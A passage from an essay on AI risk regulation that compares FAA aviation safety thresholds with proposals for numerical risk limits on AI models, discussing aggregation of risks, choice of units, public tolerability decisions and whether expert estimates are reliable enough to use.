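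The FAA partly addresses hazards that fall just on the safe side of a line by telling assessors to consider adding the probabilities of all outcomes that are at least as bad. Suppose a hazard has a 6-in-100-million chance per flight hour of killing two people without destroying the aircraft, and a 5-in-100-million chance of killing more. Each outcome is rated remote on its own, but their combined probability is 11 in 100 million, which moves the hazard up to the extremely infrequent category.

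This makes it harder to hide a large risk by dividing it into small pieces. An AI company could do the same by estimating the total chance of an event above a given size from any cause, instead of judging the risks from biology, hacking and loss of control separately.

### A numerical limit for AI

Some critics want regulators to set a maximum risk for AI, as they do for aircraft. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the EU's Code of Practice during its drafting, argues for this in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He notes that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and he wants future rules to set explicit thresholds. He doesn't propose a figure, and he concedes that thresholds are hard to define for every risk while AI risk management is so new.

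Papadatos cites as a model the FAA's limit of one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. But the FAA applies that limit to each type of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the aim for all of an aircraft's systems together as one accident per 10 million hours, or one in about 1,140 years of continuous flight. A regulator that used one in a billion as the limit on an AI model's total risk would therefore set a limit a hundred times stricter than aviation's overall aim.

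An AI limit would also need a unit. Flight hours work for aircraft because more flying means more exposure to most faults. Hours of use would work poorly for AI, since a billion hours of help with spreadsheets may be harmless while one conversation helps someone make a weapon. An annual limit for each model would be simpler, but a company could release ten similar models and get ten allowances. An annual limit for each company, covering all its models, would avoid this, but it wouldn't control the industry's total risk unless regulators divided a national limit among the companies.

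Britain's experience with Canvey Island suggests how lawmakers could choose a risk limit. They could ask independent experts to estimate the risk from a real model with its safeguards in place, publish the result and debate whether it was tolerable. That public decision would set the first limit, which lawmakers could tighten as safeguards improved. This would be slow, but it would take the decision away from the companies that profit from a release.

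The strongest objection is that the estimates may be too poor to use. If one team puts the annual chance of 1,000 deaths at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 100,000, the same model would fail a limit of one in 10,000 on the first estimate and pass on the second. Companies would also have a reason to hire the more optimistic team. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because two teams are more likely to agree on whether a model can find an unknown software flaw than on how many people will die as a result.

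Regulators could test how serious this objection is by giving several independent teams the same information about a model before its release and asking each to predict how many incidents of different sizes the model will cause in the next year. If the teams broadly agreed, and their predictions for small incidents proved accurate, a numerical limit would be more credible. If their predictions differed by a factor of a thousand, regulators would do better to rely on capability thresholds and independent safeguards for now.

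The same predictions would also be evidence about where the threshold for severe harm should be. Teams would have to predict how quickly incidents become rarer as the death toll rises, which is the number a in the earlier calculation. A year's results could show whether they were right about events with few or no deaths, but not whether the pattern continues up to thousands of deaths, where a new kind of attack might matter more than everything in the record.
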